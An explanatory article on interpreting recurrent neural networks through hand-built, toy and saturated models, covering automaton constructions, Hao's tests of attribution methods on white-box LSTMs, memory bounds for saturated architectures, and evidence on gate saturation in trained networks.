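# Simplified and toy models for interpreting recurrent neural networks, and how faithful they are to trained networks

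## What is a simplified recurrent network, and why study one?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward in a vector of numbers called its hidden state. RNNs were a standard architecture for text before the transformer, which can process all positions of a training text at once instead of in order. Newer models such as Mamba and RWKV use recurrence again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, counts them as modern RNNs.

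Training sets an RNN's weights, so nobody writes down the procedure the network follows. That procedure is hard to work out when hundreds of units affect one another at every step. Researchers therefore often study simpler models: networks with weights set by hand, very small trained networks, and reduced copies of larger ones. How much we can learn from these models about ordinary trained RNNs depends on how closely the two match.

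### The update rule and its gates

In the simplest kind of RNN, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, one equation gives the whole computation:

h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, usually a vector that stands for one symbol, and h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the previous step. The matrix W mixes the entries of the previous hidden state, the matrix U brings in the new input, and b is a constant offset. The activation function f acts on each entry separately and is often tanh, which maps any number to a value between -1 and +1. The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, and an output layer turns the hidden state into an answer, such as a yes or no about the whole sequence. Information from step 3 can affect the answer at step 300 only if the hidden state retains it through 297 updates.

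W transforms the old state in the same way whatever symbol arrives. Gates remove this limitation. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a gate as a set of soft switches, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the previous hidden state and the new input. Multiplying a memory vector by a gate, entry by entry, keeps the entries where the gate is near 1 and erases those where it is near 0.

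The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has three gates and a second vector, the memory cell c_t, beside the hidden state:

c_t = (forget gate) × c_{t-1} + (input gate) × g_t

h_t = (output gate) × tanh(c_t)

The LSTM computes the candidate g_t, the new content for the cell, much as the simple RNN computes its whole state. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell stays, the input gate how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler and has no separate cell. Its update gate z_t blends the old state with the candidate directly, h_t = (1 - z_t) × g_t + z_t × h_{t-1}, and its reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. Both designs reduce the tendency of the derivatives used to update the weights to vanish or explode over long sequences.

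### Automata, and a network that is one

The hidden state can be compared to the state of a finite automaton, an older kind of machine with finitely many states. The automaton starts in one state, moves between states according to a fixed table as it reads symbols, and accepts a sequence if it ends in one of certain designated states. For example, a machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s needs only two states, even and odd. It starts in even, switches on every 1, stays put on every 0, and accepts if it ends in odd. On the string 110, it goes to odd, returns to even and stays there, so it rejects.

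An RNN can imitate this parity machine exactly. The new state is the exclusive-or of the old state and the incoming bit, and Cotterell and colleagues point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of university lecture notes, that a single layer cannot compute that function. They get around this with a construction they credit to Marvin Minsky, which has one unit for every pair of a state and the symbol just read, which makes four units for parity. The activation function is a step function that outputs 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise.

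Suppose the network is in the even state and reads a 1. W h adds 1 to each pair the machine could reach from the even state, namely (even, 0) and (odd, 1). U x adds 1 to each pair that contains the symbol 1, namely (even, 1) and (odd, 1). The offset b subtracts 1 from every pair. Only (odd, 1) ends above zero, at 1 + 1 - 1 = 1, so only that unit switches on.

The same recipe works for any finite automaton. Conversely, an RNN with d units that can each only be 0 or 1 has at most 2^d hidden states, so it is a finite automaton. Cotterell and colleagues note that something similar holds for every RNN on a real computer, because computers store numbers with finite precision. But with hundreds of units, the automaton has far too many states for anyone to learn much from it.

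### Interpretation and fidelity

We can fully explain what each weight in the four-unit parity network does. A mechanistic interpretation aims to explain a given network in the same way, by describing the algorithm it runs in terms of its own weights and activations (the values its units take). Under the definition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), people understand a network if their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it.

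The ambition is older than the name, and much of its early history concerns RNNs. Barez and colleagues include in that history Elman's 1991 study of the path a hidden state takes as a network reads a sentence, work in the 1990s that extracted finite automata from RNNs, and a search in the mid-2010s through individual units, some of which tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

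Fidelity is how closely a simplified model matches a trained network. Researchers can compare the two systems' outputs, their internal states, and their responses to interventions, which overwrite part of the hidden state and let the computation continue. Matching outputs alone are weak evidence of fidelity. For example, a network that counts every 1 it reads and checks at the end whether the total is odd gives the same answer as the parity machine on every string. But the parity machine is in the same state after 11 as after 1111, while the counting network is in different states, and adding 2 to the network's count has no counterpart in the parity machine.

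*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement between a network's behaviour and reality, from faithfulness, which is agreement between its internal mechanism and an interpretation. It treats interventions as the test of faithfulness. However, more than one interpretation may pass such a test. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different algorithms could be causally aligned with the same network.

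### Three things that go by the same name

"Simplified model" can mean three different objects, and what it would take for them to be faithful differs.

An idealised or hand-built network has weights or activations that a researcher chose for convenience. Examples are the parity network above and a network in the saturated limit, where every unit is at an extreme of its range. The explanation of a hand-built network is true by construction, but it is an open question whether training ever produces networks that work this way.

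A toy network, by contrast, is trained in the ordinary way, but its task and size are small enough to study. The networks in the AlgZoo collection are examples. Nobody designed the weights, so an interpretation of the network can be wrong, and faithfulness here means how well the interpretation matches the toy network itself. Even a perfect account of the toy network leaves open whether a larger network trained on richer data does the same thing.

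A simplified copy replaces one particular trained network with something easier to read, such as an automaton, a linear approximation or a network with fewer units. It should be faithful to the original, including on inputs that the researcher did not use to fit it. Two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, so a copy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, and failing to find a mechanism in the copy does not prove that the original lacks it. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. Their examples come from research on transformers, but the reasoning does not depend on the architecture. One remedy they propose is the interchange intervention, in which researchers write part of the internal state from one input into a run on another and check whether the copy and the original respond alike.

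The same automaton can be a simplified copy of one RNN and the plan for another. When a researcher extracts it from a trained RNN, it may describe that RNN inaccurately, but it exactly describes a new RNN built from it by Minsky's method. Confusing the two uses makes the extracted automaton's accuracy seem more certain than it is.

### What simple networks are good for

The most obvious reason to study simplified recurrent networks is that they can be analyzed exactly. Cotterell and colleagues remark that most, if not all, theoretical frameworks for neural models rest on simplifying assumptions. In an RNN, the activation function is often what makes exact analysis difficult. They replace it with a step function and prove that the resulting Elman networks are equivalent to deterministic probabilistic finite automata, which are finite-state machines that assign a probability to each transition.

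Simple networks can also have a known correct explanation, if somebody wrote the weights by hand or compiled a program into them. A researcher can run an interpretation method on such a network and check whether it recovers that explanation. This check is useful because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, it is hard to tell a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible. They list interpretations that looked convincing and later proved false. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still named toy models with known mechanisms among the possible foundations for the shared benchmarks that the field lacks.

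*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) applies this kind of check to attribution methods for recurrent networks. An attribution method scores each input symbol by its influence on the output, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap. If a heatmap for a trained network looks strange, either the method is wrong or the network really does rely on unexpected symbols. Hao removed this ambiguity by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand so that they solve three tasks perfectly.

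The counting task is to say whether a string contains more a's than b's. Hao's network for it has one hidden unit. Its gates stay open, and the value in its memory cell goes up by a fixed amount for each a and down by the same amount for each b. A correct heatmap should give a's and b's scores of about equal size and opposite sign.

For the subsequence task, the network must report whether a string over a, b, c and d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, where the two letters must appear in order but need not be adjacent. Hao built two networks that give the same answer on every string. One keeps seven counters. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's seen so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. After aaabbc, their values are 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, in units of the increment. The other network simulates a finite automaton, again with one unit for each combination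 of state and latest symbol. For both networks, only letters that form part of one of the listed pairs in the string should receive a score.

The bracket task is to predict the next valid closing bracket in a string of round and square brackets. The network stores a stack of up to k unclosed brackets in 2k + 1 units. The last unclosed bracket should get the largest score.

Hao ran five methods on these networks:

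- Occlusion replaces one symbol with a vector of zeros and records the change in the output score.
- Saliency takes the derivative of the output score with respect to the input.
- Gradient × input multiplies that derivative by the value of the input.
- Integrated gradients adds up derivatives along a straight path from an all-zero input to the real one. The aim is to cope with units on the flat end of their activation function, where the derivative almost vanishes.
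- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Of the resulting combinations, only gradient × input and integrated gradients on the counting task fully met Hao's expectations. Occlusion came close on that task, but gave smaller scores to whichever letter was rarer. LRP gave zeros to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. Saliency gave zeros throughout, because the derivatives for a and b are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added into one score per symbol.

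On the subsequence network with counters, every method except saliency highlighted roughly the right symbols, with some gaps. LRP missed the first letter of each pair. In aacb, occlusion and gradient × input gave neither a any credit, since deleting one leaves the other to complete ab. The results were much worse on the automaton network, which gave the same answers on the same strings. Saliency, gradient × input and LRP scored only the last symbol, and integrated gradients showed no obvious pattern. Occlusion also looked erratic, but Hao could explain why: a vector of zeros erases the hidden state, which returns the automaton to its start. On the bracket task, the three methods based on derivatives returned only zeros. LRP found the matching bracket where there was one, and occlusion sometimes found it.

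Hao also quantified the comparison for the subsequence task. The test starts with a string that contains at least one of the pairs, deletes the symbol with the highest score, recomputes the scores and repeats until no pair is left. With better scores, less of the string has to be deleted. Hao averaged the results over 100 random strings.

| Method | Share deleted, counter network | Share deleted, automaton network |
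|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random deletion | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients performs close to the optimum on one network and close to random deletion on another, although the two networks classify every string the same way. Someone who has trained an LSTM does not know which of the two it resembles and so, as Hao argues, cannot know whether the method suits it.

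### The standing objection

The features that make a simplified model easy to analyse may be ones that ordinary networks lack. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on small toy models may favour methods that fail to generalise to realistic settings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mechanistic methods as still largely limited to small or simplified models, so this concern extends beyond RNNs.

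Hao's own measurements give it some support. A gate in these LSTMs is the sigmoid of a large constant m, so its value is just below 1. Hao suspected that this saturation caused LRP's blank scores on the counting task, and tested different values of m on 1,000 strings. At m = 6, the gates are at 0.998, the network classifies 99.8% of the strings correctly, and 6.5% of the heatmaps have the blank stretch. At m = 10, accuracy rounds to 100.0% and the share of heatmaps with the blank stretch rises to 92.3%. The blanks therefore come mostly from how close the gates are to 1, which the designer chose, and a network with slightly less saturated gates avoids most of them with almost the same accuracy. Hao also attributes the all-zero heatmaps on the bracket task to saturation. Integrated gradients is more robust, but it still produced visibly different heatmaps for three versions of the counter network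 whose increments differ by less than 0.001.

Defenders of simple test cases can answer that a method that fails on an easy case cannot be trusted on a hard one. That is a good answer for some of the failures Hao reports. Saliency's scores would still cancel with looser gates, because the network weighs a and b equally and oppositely. Occlusion gives no relevance to the two a's in aacb, and this failure should recur wherever either of two inputs is enough and the spare does not change the output score. Neither failure requires a unit at the end of its range. The blank heatmaps are weaker evidence against the methods, because they carry over to trained LSTMs only to the extent that training also drives gates and units to their extremes.

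## What does a recurrent network compute when its units saturate?

A unit saturates when its output is close to either end of its range, as the gates did in Hao's LSTMs. If every unit in an RNN saturated at every step, each would act like a switch. Such a network is much easier to analyse than a network of tanh units, and there are theorems about what each kind of RNN can remember under this assumption.

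### The saturated network

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, arrived at the switches by taking a limit. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. Multiply every weight and offset by the same factor ρ, and let ρ grow without bound:

f_sat(x; θ) = lim f(x; ρθ) as ρ → ∞

The result is called the saturated network. Merrill first called it the asymptotic network and renamed it after talking to Gail Weiss, as he recounts in *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks*, an informal summary of the paper.

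A sigmoid unit whose weighted input sums to 0.5 outputs 0.62 at ρ = 1, 0.99 at ρ = 10, and within 10^-21 of 1 at ρ = 100. If the input sums to -0.5, the output approaches 0 in the same way. As ρ grows, the sigmoid approaches a step from 0 to 1 at zero, and tanh approaches a step from -1 to 1, so only the sign of the sum matters. The exception is a sum of exactly zero, where the sigmoid stays at 1/2 and tanh at 0 for every ρ. The survey *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) sets such ties aside on the grounds that almost no choice of weights produces one.

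The limit was a response to an older theorem that made RNNs look far more powerful. In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a simple RNN can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. Their proof lets a unit store a number with as many digits as it needs and lets the network keep computing after the input has ended. Trained networks normally do neither. Merrill therefore gives the network exactly one step per symbol, and the limit stops a unit from storing a long message in its decimal places.

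### A latch made from one unit

The smallest useful example has one unit and two weights:

h_t = tanh(ρ(h_{t-1} + 2x_t))

The input x_t is +1, -1 or 0, and the unit starts at h = -1. In the limit, the unit outputs the sign of h_{t-1} + 2x_t. If the input is +1, this sum is 1 or 3, so the unit goes to +1 whatever its previous state. If the input is -1, the unit goes to -1. If the input is 0, the sum is just the previous state, so the unit keeps it. This is a set/reset latch, which stores one bit. After a single +1, the unit stays at +1 for as long as the input is 0.

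With finite weights, the outcome depends on ρ:

| Step | Input | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1 |

At ρ = 2, the unit settles near 0.96 and so retains a memory of the input, while at ρ = 0.5 it loses about half its value at every step and is soon close to 0. The threshold is ρ = 1. While the input is 0, the update is h → tanh(ρh), which has slope ρ at zero. If the slope is 1 or less, tanh(ρh) is smaller than h for every positive h, so each step shrinks the value and the only fixed point (a state that the update leaves unchanged) is 0. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve starts out above the line y = h and crosses it at a larger h, because tanh never exceeds 1. This crossing is a stable fixed point, and there is a matching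 one on the negative side. At exactly ρ = 1, the value still decays to 0, but slowly, and is about 0.12 after a hundred zeros.

The saturated version of a network can therefore compute something that the network itself does not. The networks with ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 2 also have the same saturated version, because their weights differ only by a common factor, so a researcher cannot tell from the saturated version alone which network it came from. Before using a saturated version as a simplified copy of a trained network, a researcher has to compare the two on long inputs.

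However, a network can behave like its saturated version without being saturated. At ρ = 1.1, the stored value settles at about 0.50, halfway to the extreme, yet the unit still holds its bit indefinitely and responds correctly to every +1 and -1. The bit is just easier to flip, because pushing the state down by a little over 0.5 is enough, compared with about 0.96 at ρ = 2.

The starting value of -1 also matters. Many RNNs start at zero instead, and a latch that starts at zero stays there, at any ρ, until its first nonzero input. It would therefore have a third state even in the limit.

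### Listing the states

A saturated Elman network with k units has at most 2^k hidden states, so a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol describes it completely. For the latch, the table has six entries. We can also write the latch's update as a logical rule in which the new bit is on if the input is "set", or if the old bit is on and the input is not "reset". Every saturated unit has such a rule, because whether a weighted sum of bits exceeds zero depends only on which bits are on.

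Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, interpret the network as logic in the same way without assuming infinite weights. Following earlier work, they choose a cut-off β and consider only networks in which every unit's input is always below -β or above β. If we treat the sigmoid as exactly 0 below -β and exactly 1 above β, the hidden state is a string of bits.

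For a large network, the table is far too long to read, although the sequences of interest may reach only a few of its rows. Even when a network uses all its states, listing them can be a poor explanation. Svete and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the next symbol from the last few. If it remembers four letters of a 26-letter alphabet, the equivalent automaton has 26^4 = 456,976 states, but the hidden state needs only about 20 bits, five for each letter. "It stores the last four letters" is a far better explanation than a table with nearly half a million rows, and to find it we have to look at what the different bits store.

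Even without saturation, finite precision makes an RNN a finite automaton, but a much larger one. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) counts 2^(mk) possible hidden states for a simple RNN with m hidden units of k bits each. For 100 units of 32 bits, that is 2^3200 states, compared with 2^100 after saturation.

### How much each architecture can remember

Merrill compared architectures by how many different hidden states a saturated network of each type can reach on inputs of length n, with the weights chosen to maximize that number. The base-2 logarithm of the number is the architecture's memory in bits.

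A saturated Elman network with k hidden units has at most 2^k states, however long the input is, so its memory is constant and it is a finite automaton. Conversely, every finite automaton can be implemented as a saturated Elman network. The proof is essentially Minsky's construction, with saturated tanh units serving as the step functions.

The GRU is no stronger. In the limit, its update gate is exactly 0 or 1, so each entry of the hidden state either keeps its old value or takes the candidate's value, which is -1 or +1. It never adds the two. If every entry starts at 0, each can only be -1, 0 or +1, so a hidden state with k entries has at most 3^k possible values.

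In the LSTM, separate gates control the old content and the new, so the cell can keep the one and add the other. In the limit, both gates are 0 or 1 and the candidate is -1 or +1, and the update of each cell becomes

c_t = a × c_{t-1} + b, with a equal to 0 or 1, and b equal to -1, 0 or +1.

The cell's value rises by one, falls by one or stays the same when a is 1, and the network discards the old count when a is 0. After n symbols, the cell holds a whole number between -n and n, so there are 2n + 1 possibilities for one cell and (2n + 1)^k for k cells. The memory in bits grows as log n, and is about 11 bits for one cell after 1,000 symbols.

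This makes the saturated LSTM resemble a counter machine, a finite automaton with counters that it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. The match is not exact. According to Merrill's follow-up paper, *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020), a saturated LSTM can recognise all the languages of a simplified class of counter machines, but only languages that general counter machines can also recognise.

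Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, constructed an LSTM that shows how the comparison with zero works. On strings of a's followed by b's, it computes the number of a's minus the number of b's but never goes below zero. It has one cell, and its forget and output gates stay open:

input gate = σ(ρ(10h_{t-1} - 2[x_t = b] + 1))

candidate = tanh(ρ([x_t = a] - [x_t = b]))

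h_t = tanh(c_t)

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. When an a arrives, the sum in the input gate is positive, so the gate opens and the cell goes up by 1. When a b arrives and the cell holds at least 1, h_{t-1} is at least 0.76, so the sum is at least 7.6 - 2 + 1 = 6.6. The gate opens, and the cell goes down by 1. When a b arrives and the cell is at zero, the sum is -1 and the gate shuts, so the cell stays at zero. On aabbb, the cell therefore goes 1, 2, 1, 0, 0.

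The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster relative of the LSTM, cannot do this. Its gates depend only on the last few input symbols and never on the hidden state, so it can count, but its count cannot affect what it does next. Its memory grows as log n, like the LSTM's, so Merrill and colleagues use a second property, rational recurrence, to separate the two. A network is rationally recurrent if weighted finite automata can compute its hidden state. A weighted finite automaton has a number on each transition. It multiplies the numbers along each path that fits the string, then adds up the products.

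The proof that the LSTM lacks the property uses a table whose entry in row i and column j, counting from 0, is the value the LSTM computes for i a's followed by j b's. The first rows are 0 0 0, then 1 0 0, then 2 1 0, and so on. Each new row has a non-zero entry in a column where all the earlier rows have zeros, so it is not a linear combination of them. A weighted automaton with r states can produce at most r linearly independent rows, so none can produce this table, which has infinitely many. Saturated QRNNs, Elman networks and GRUs all have the property.

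Extra layers on top of the hidden state make up for some of the difference between QRNNs and LSTMs. An LSTM can recognise the strings of n a's followed by n b's if a single layer reads its final state, while a QRNN needs two layers. But Merrill and colleagues constructed a language that an LSTM can recognise with no extra layers and a QRNN cannot recognise with any number of them.

An RNN with a stack can push symbols onto an external store and remove them in reverse order. By pushing the whole input, it can reach 2^n states (n bits) on binary strings of length n. No network can reach more, because there are only 2^n such strings.

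| Saturated network | What one step can do to its memory | Memory after n symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | Set each unit to -1 or +1 | Constant |
| GRU | Keep each entry or set it to -1 or +1 | Constant |
| QRNN | Count, guided by recent symbols only | Grows as log n |
| LSTM | Count, and react when a count is zero | Grows as log n |
| RNN with a stack | Push or pop a symbol | Grows as n |

These growth rates rule out some tasks. To check whether the second half of a string is the first half reversed, with a marker in the middle, a network must reach the marker in a different state for each possible first half. Halves of 100 binary symbols require about 10^30 states. A saturated LSTM with ten cells can be in at most about 10^26 by then, even counting its output gates, so some different first halves must leave it in the same state. Brackets of two kinds cause the same problem because the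 network's state has to record the order in which they opened, while a single counter is enough for brackets of one kind.

These results depend on what we assume about the network's arithmetic. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) traces the contradictory claims about RNNs, which range from Turing machines to finite automata, to different models of arithmetic. If a network's values come from a fixed finite set, reading symbols can transform its state in only finitely many ways, and this is true of the LSTM too. A cell stored as a 32-bit floating-point number can no longer count in steps of one after 2^24, or about 16.8 million, so on a real computer it works as a counter only up to some length. The theorems also describe the best possible weights in the limit, and trained networks may do less or, as Merrill's own experiments showed, more.

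The theory also fits less well for many recent recurrent models, which update their state linearly, with no tanh around it, so large weights do not force the state to -1 or +1. Researchers study these models through the eigenvalues of the matrix that updates the state, which are the factors by which it scales the state in particular directions. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that a linear RNN with finite precision cannot compute parity if all these factors are positive. A negative factor helps because the network can track parity with a number that changes sign at every 1, which requires multiplying it by -1.

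### Automata that stay stable at finite weights

Nobody can run a network with infinite weights, but Merrill proved that finite weights are enough for all strings up to any chosen length. That proof leaves open whether longer strings need larger weights. Omlin and Giles (1996) had already proved, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, that for finite automata they do not. They wanted to explain why RNNs trained to imitate automata got worse on long strings. They attributed this to internal states that drift as the network runs, so they built a network whose states do not drift.

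The network has one sigmoid unit for each state of the automaton and one more for the answer. Each input symbol selects its own set of weights between the units. If a symbol takes the automaton from state j to a different state i, the weight from unit j to unit i is +H, and the weight from unit j to itself is -H. If the symbol leaves the automaton in state j, the weight from unit j to itself is +H. The offset of every unit is -H/2, and the remaining weights between state units are zero.

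Suppose unit j is on, all the others are off, and a symbol arrives that leads to state i. Unit i receives H - H/2 = H/2, unit j receives -H - H/2 = -3H/2, and every other unit receives -H/2. At H = 6, their outputs are about 0.95, 0.0001 and 0.05. The right unit is on, but the others are not fully off, and their small outputs affect the next step.

Whether the leaks die out or build up depends on H. In the simplest case, a unit's output x follows the rule x → 1/(1 + exp(H(1 - 2x)/2)). The slope of this curve at its midpoint is H/4, and for H > 4 there are two stable fixed points, one low and one high. This is the same latch in different units, since substituting h = 2x - 1 gives h → tanh((H/4)h), and H = 4 corresponds to ρ = 1. Above this threshold, each step pulls a slightly wrong value back towards the nearby stable fixed point.

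A unit that receives leaks from many others needs a larger H. Omlin and Giles plot the worst case for H = 8. With leaks from one or two units, the low and high values stay separate, but with four, only one fixed point remains, and a unit that should be off gradually turns on.

They tested the construction on a randomly generated automaton with 100 states, using 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each and raising H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. The network classified poorly at low H, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made no errors above 6.3. An H of about 6 was enough for random automata with any number of states, but H has to grow with the size of the automaton when one symbol leads from a great many states to the same state. An H of 6.3 corresponds to a ρ of about 1.6 in the latch, where an isolated unit would rest at about 0.06 or 0.94. So a network whose units are only moderately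 close to their extremes can match its saturated version on strings of any length.

Counters do not have this stability. An LSTM can count by adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. If its forget and input gates both equal the sigmoid of 6, about 0.9975, as in one of Hao's networks, the forget gate loses a little of the count at every step, and nothing pulls the count back to a whole number. After 20 a's and 20 b's, the cell holds -0.94 instead of 0, which is close to the -1 that a perfect counter would hold after one extra b. The count also never exceeds about 403, however many a's arrive. Doubling the weights that set the gates reduces the error after the same string to about -0.0025 and raises the ceiling to about 163,000, but both problems return on longer strings. An LSTM with finite weights therefore matches its saturated version only up to a certain string length, whereas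 the latch and the automaton match theirs at any length.

### Saturation and the gradient

The property that makes a stored bit safe also makes it hard to learn. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how much a small change in an early state would alter the final output. While the latch holds its bit, the derivative of each state with respect to the one before is ρ(1 - h_t²), which is about 0.17 at ρ = 2. Over ten zeros, these factors multiply to less than one fifty-millionth, so the gradient carries almost no information about the input that set the bit. At ρ = 10, a single step shrinks the gradient to less than a ten-millionth of its size. In the limit of infinite ρ, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist.

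Omlin and Giles use the fact that a fixed point is stable only if the slope there is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The gradient is multiplied by that same slope at each step, so an update that corrects small errors must also shrink the gradient. A latch below the threshold loses the bit, and its gradient still shrinks, by a factor of about one half per step at ρ = 0.5. The gradient lasts longest near ρ = 1, where the memory is least secure.

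The LSTM partly avoids this conflict. A forget gate close to 1 passes the gradient along the memory cell almost undiminished, because the cell carries its old value over by addition and does not squash it again. But the weights that control the gate then hardly change in training, because a sigmoid at 0.9975 has a slope of about 0.0025, a hundredth of its maximum.

Training a network that starts fully saturated would thus be difficult, but training could still produce a nearly saturated one. Merrill argues in his survey that weights tend to keep growing during training, and that if they all grow in proportion, the network approaches the limit that defines a saturated network. He cites a measurement from a transformer, T5, in which the overall size of the weights grew roughly as the square root of the number of training steps. He adds that the argument becomes less clear if the step size shrinks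 quickly, because the weights then settle at a finite size. Weight growth could also change what a network does during training, as it would for a latch that passes ρ = 1.

Noise may also encourage saturation, since it easily corrupts values between the extremes. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) found that networks trained with noisy activations developed discrete states like those of an automaton, even though their activations were not rounded.

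### What the limit leaves out

A tanh unit can take many values between -1 and +1, but the saturated limit excludes them by definition. Korsky and Berwick show how much a network could do with these values if it had unlimited precision. They store a stack of open brackets in one number, s, which starts at 0. An opening round bracket changes s to s/2, and an opening square bracket changes it to s/2 + 1/2. Closing brackets reverse these changes, so a round one changes s to 2s and a square one changes it to 2s - 1. On the string [()[()]], s goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 0. While any bracket is open, the first binary digit of s after the point is 0 if the most recent unclosed bracket is round and 1 if it is square.

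A simple RNN with six hidden units, plus some extra units to catch mismatched brackets, can recognise balanced strings with any number of bracket kinds. Its activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. No saturated Elman network or LSTM can do this even for two kinds. According to Merrill's survey, a network of step-function units is a finite automaton, but adding just three units that can hold arbitrary fractions gives it the full power of a Turing machine.

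Merrill defends the limit by arguing that such codes are too fragile to matter. In the bracket code, each closing bracket doubles any error in s, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten of them. He thinks gradient descent is unlikely to find solutions that a tiny change in the weights would destroy. That is a plausible reason to ignore deep stacks stored in a single number, but it does not apply to every use of graded values.

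The latch at ρ = 0.5 is a simple counterexample. It loses its bit within a few steps, but until then the size of h indicates roughly how recently the last +1 or -1 arrived. A network could use this, for example, to give recent words more weight than older ones. This doesn't require much precision, and small errors in h shrink at each step. The saturated version records which of the two inputs came last, but not when it arrived.

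## Do ordinary trained recurrent networks saturate?

Studying saturated networks could help us understand ordinary trained RNNs in two ways. A particular trained network might be close enough to its own saturated version that we could explain it by studying that version. Or saturated networks might only help us predict what training can achieve. An architecture would learn the tasks that its saturated version can perform and fail on the rest, whether or not its individual units saturate.

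Neither claim implies the other. A latch at ρ = 1.1 does the same job as its saturated version, although its values are only halfway to the extremes. An LSTM counter with gates close to 1 looks saturated but drifts away from its saturated version on long strings. Researchers can measure closeness from the gates and units. Experiments on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, mostly test learnability.

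### Gates in language models

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured saturation directly. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and simple RNNs with one to three layers to predict the next character in either *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) or the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). The single-layer LSTMs had between 64 and 512 cells. While the networks processed new text, the researchers recorded how often each gate was below 0.1 ("left-saturated") or above 0.9 ("right-saturated").

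The gates in the upper two layers of a three-layer LSTM were nearly binary. Several forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells could hold a value for long periods. No forget gate stayed below 0.1, where it would have wiped its cell at every step. No output gate stayed permanently open or shut.

The first layer's gates, by contrast, spent much of their time between 0.1 and 0.9 in all the models. In the first layer of a GRU, the reset gates almost never opened fully, and the update gates rarely kept all of the old state. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that this layer barely uses its previous state, but say they struggle to explain why. They plot the results with one dot per gate and don't give an overall percentage.

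The cut-off of 0.9 is also loose, because two gates that both count as saturated can differ greatly in how long their cells retain information. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 keeps only 35% of its content after ten steps and 12% after twenty. Yet one cell in these networks tracked a quotation for about 230 characters. To keep half its value for that long with nothing added, a cell needs an average forget gate of about 0.997.

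Other measurements suggest that saturation varies with layer, architecture and training. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) applied the same cut-offs to a two-layer LSTM that classifies radio signals. It also found little saturation in the first layer, where no forget gate was right-saturated. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) compared language models trained on newspaper text and found that the memory of a simple RNN was much more saturated than that of an LSTM.

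Even within one network, saturation can depend on the input. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) finds that a few cells in a GRU evaluating arithmetic expressions spent a growing share of the time right-saturated. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) reports clear differences in gate use between models trained with and without extra guidance. Knowing that a network is a GRU is therefore not enough to tell whether its gates saturate.

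### Counters in an LSTM trained on newspaper text

Even if the gates are near 0 and 1, the memory they control need not be discrete, because the candidate values can still vary. In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) trained a single-layer LSTM with 1,000 cells to predict the next word in *Wall Street Journal* text, then plotted how often each internal value occurred, including the values in memory.

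The forget gates clustered near 0 and 1, with more of them near 1. The update to each cell (the input gate times the candidate) clustered near -1, 0 and +1. The cell values therefore had peaks at whole numbers, as in a saturated LSTM. Shibata and colleagues call this semi-quantisation because there were also values between the peaks. They report the same pattern for other datasets and network sizes.

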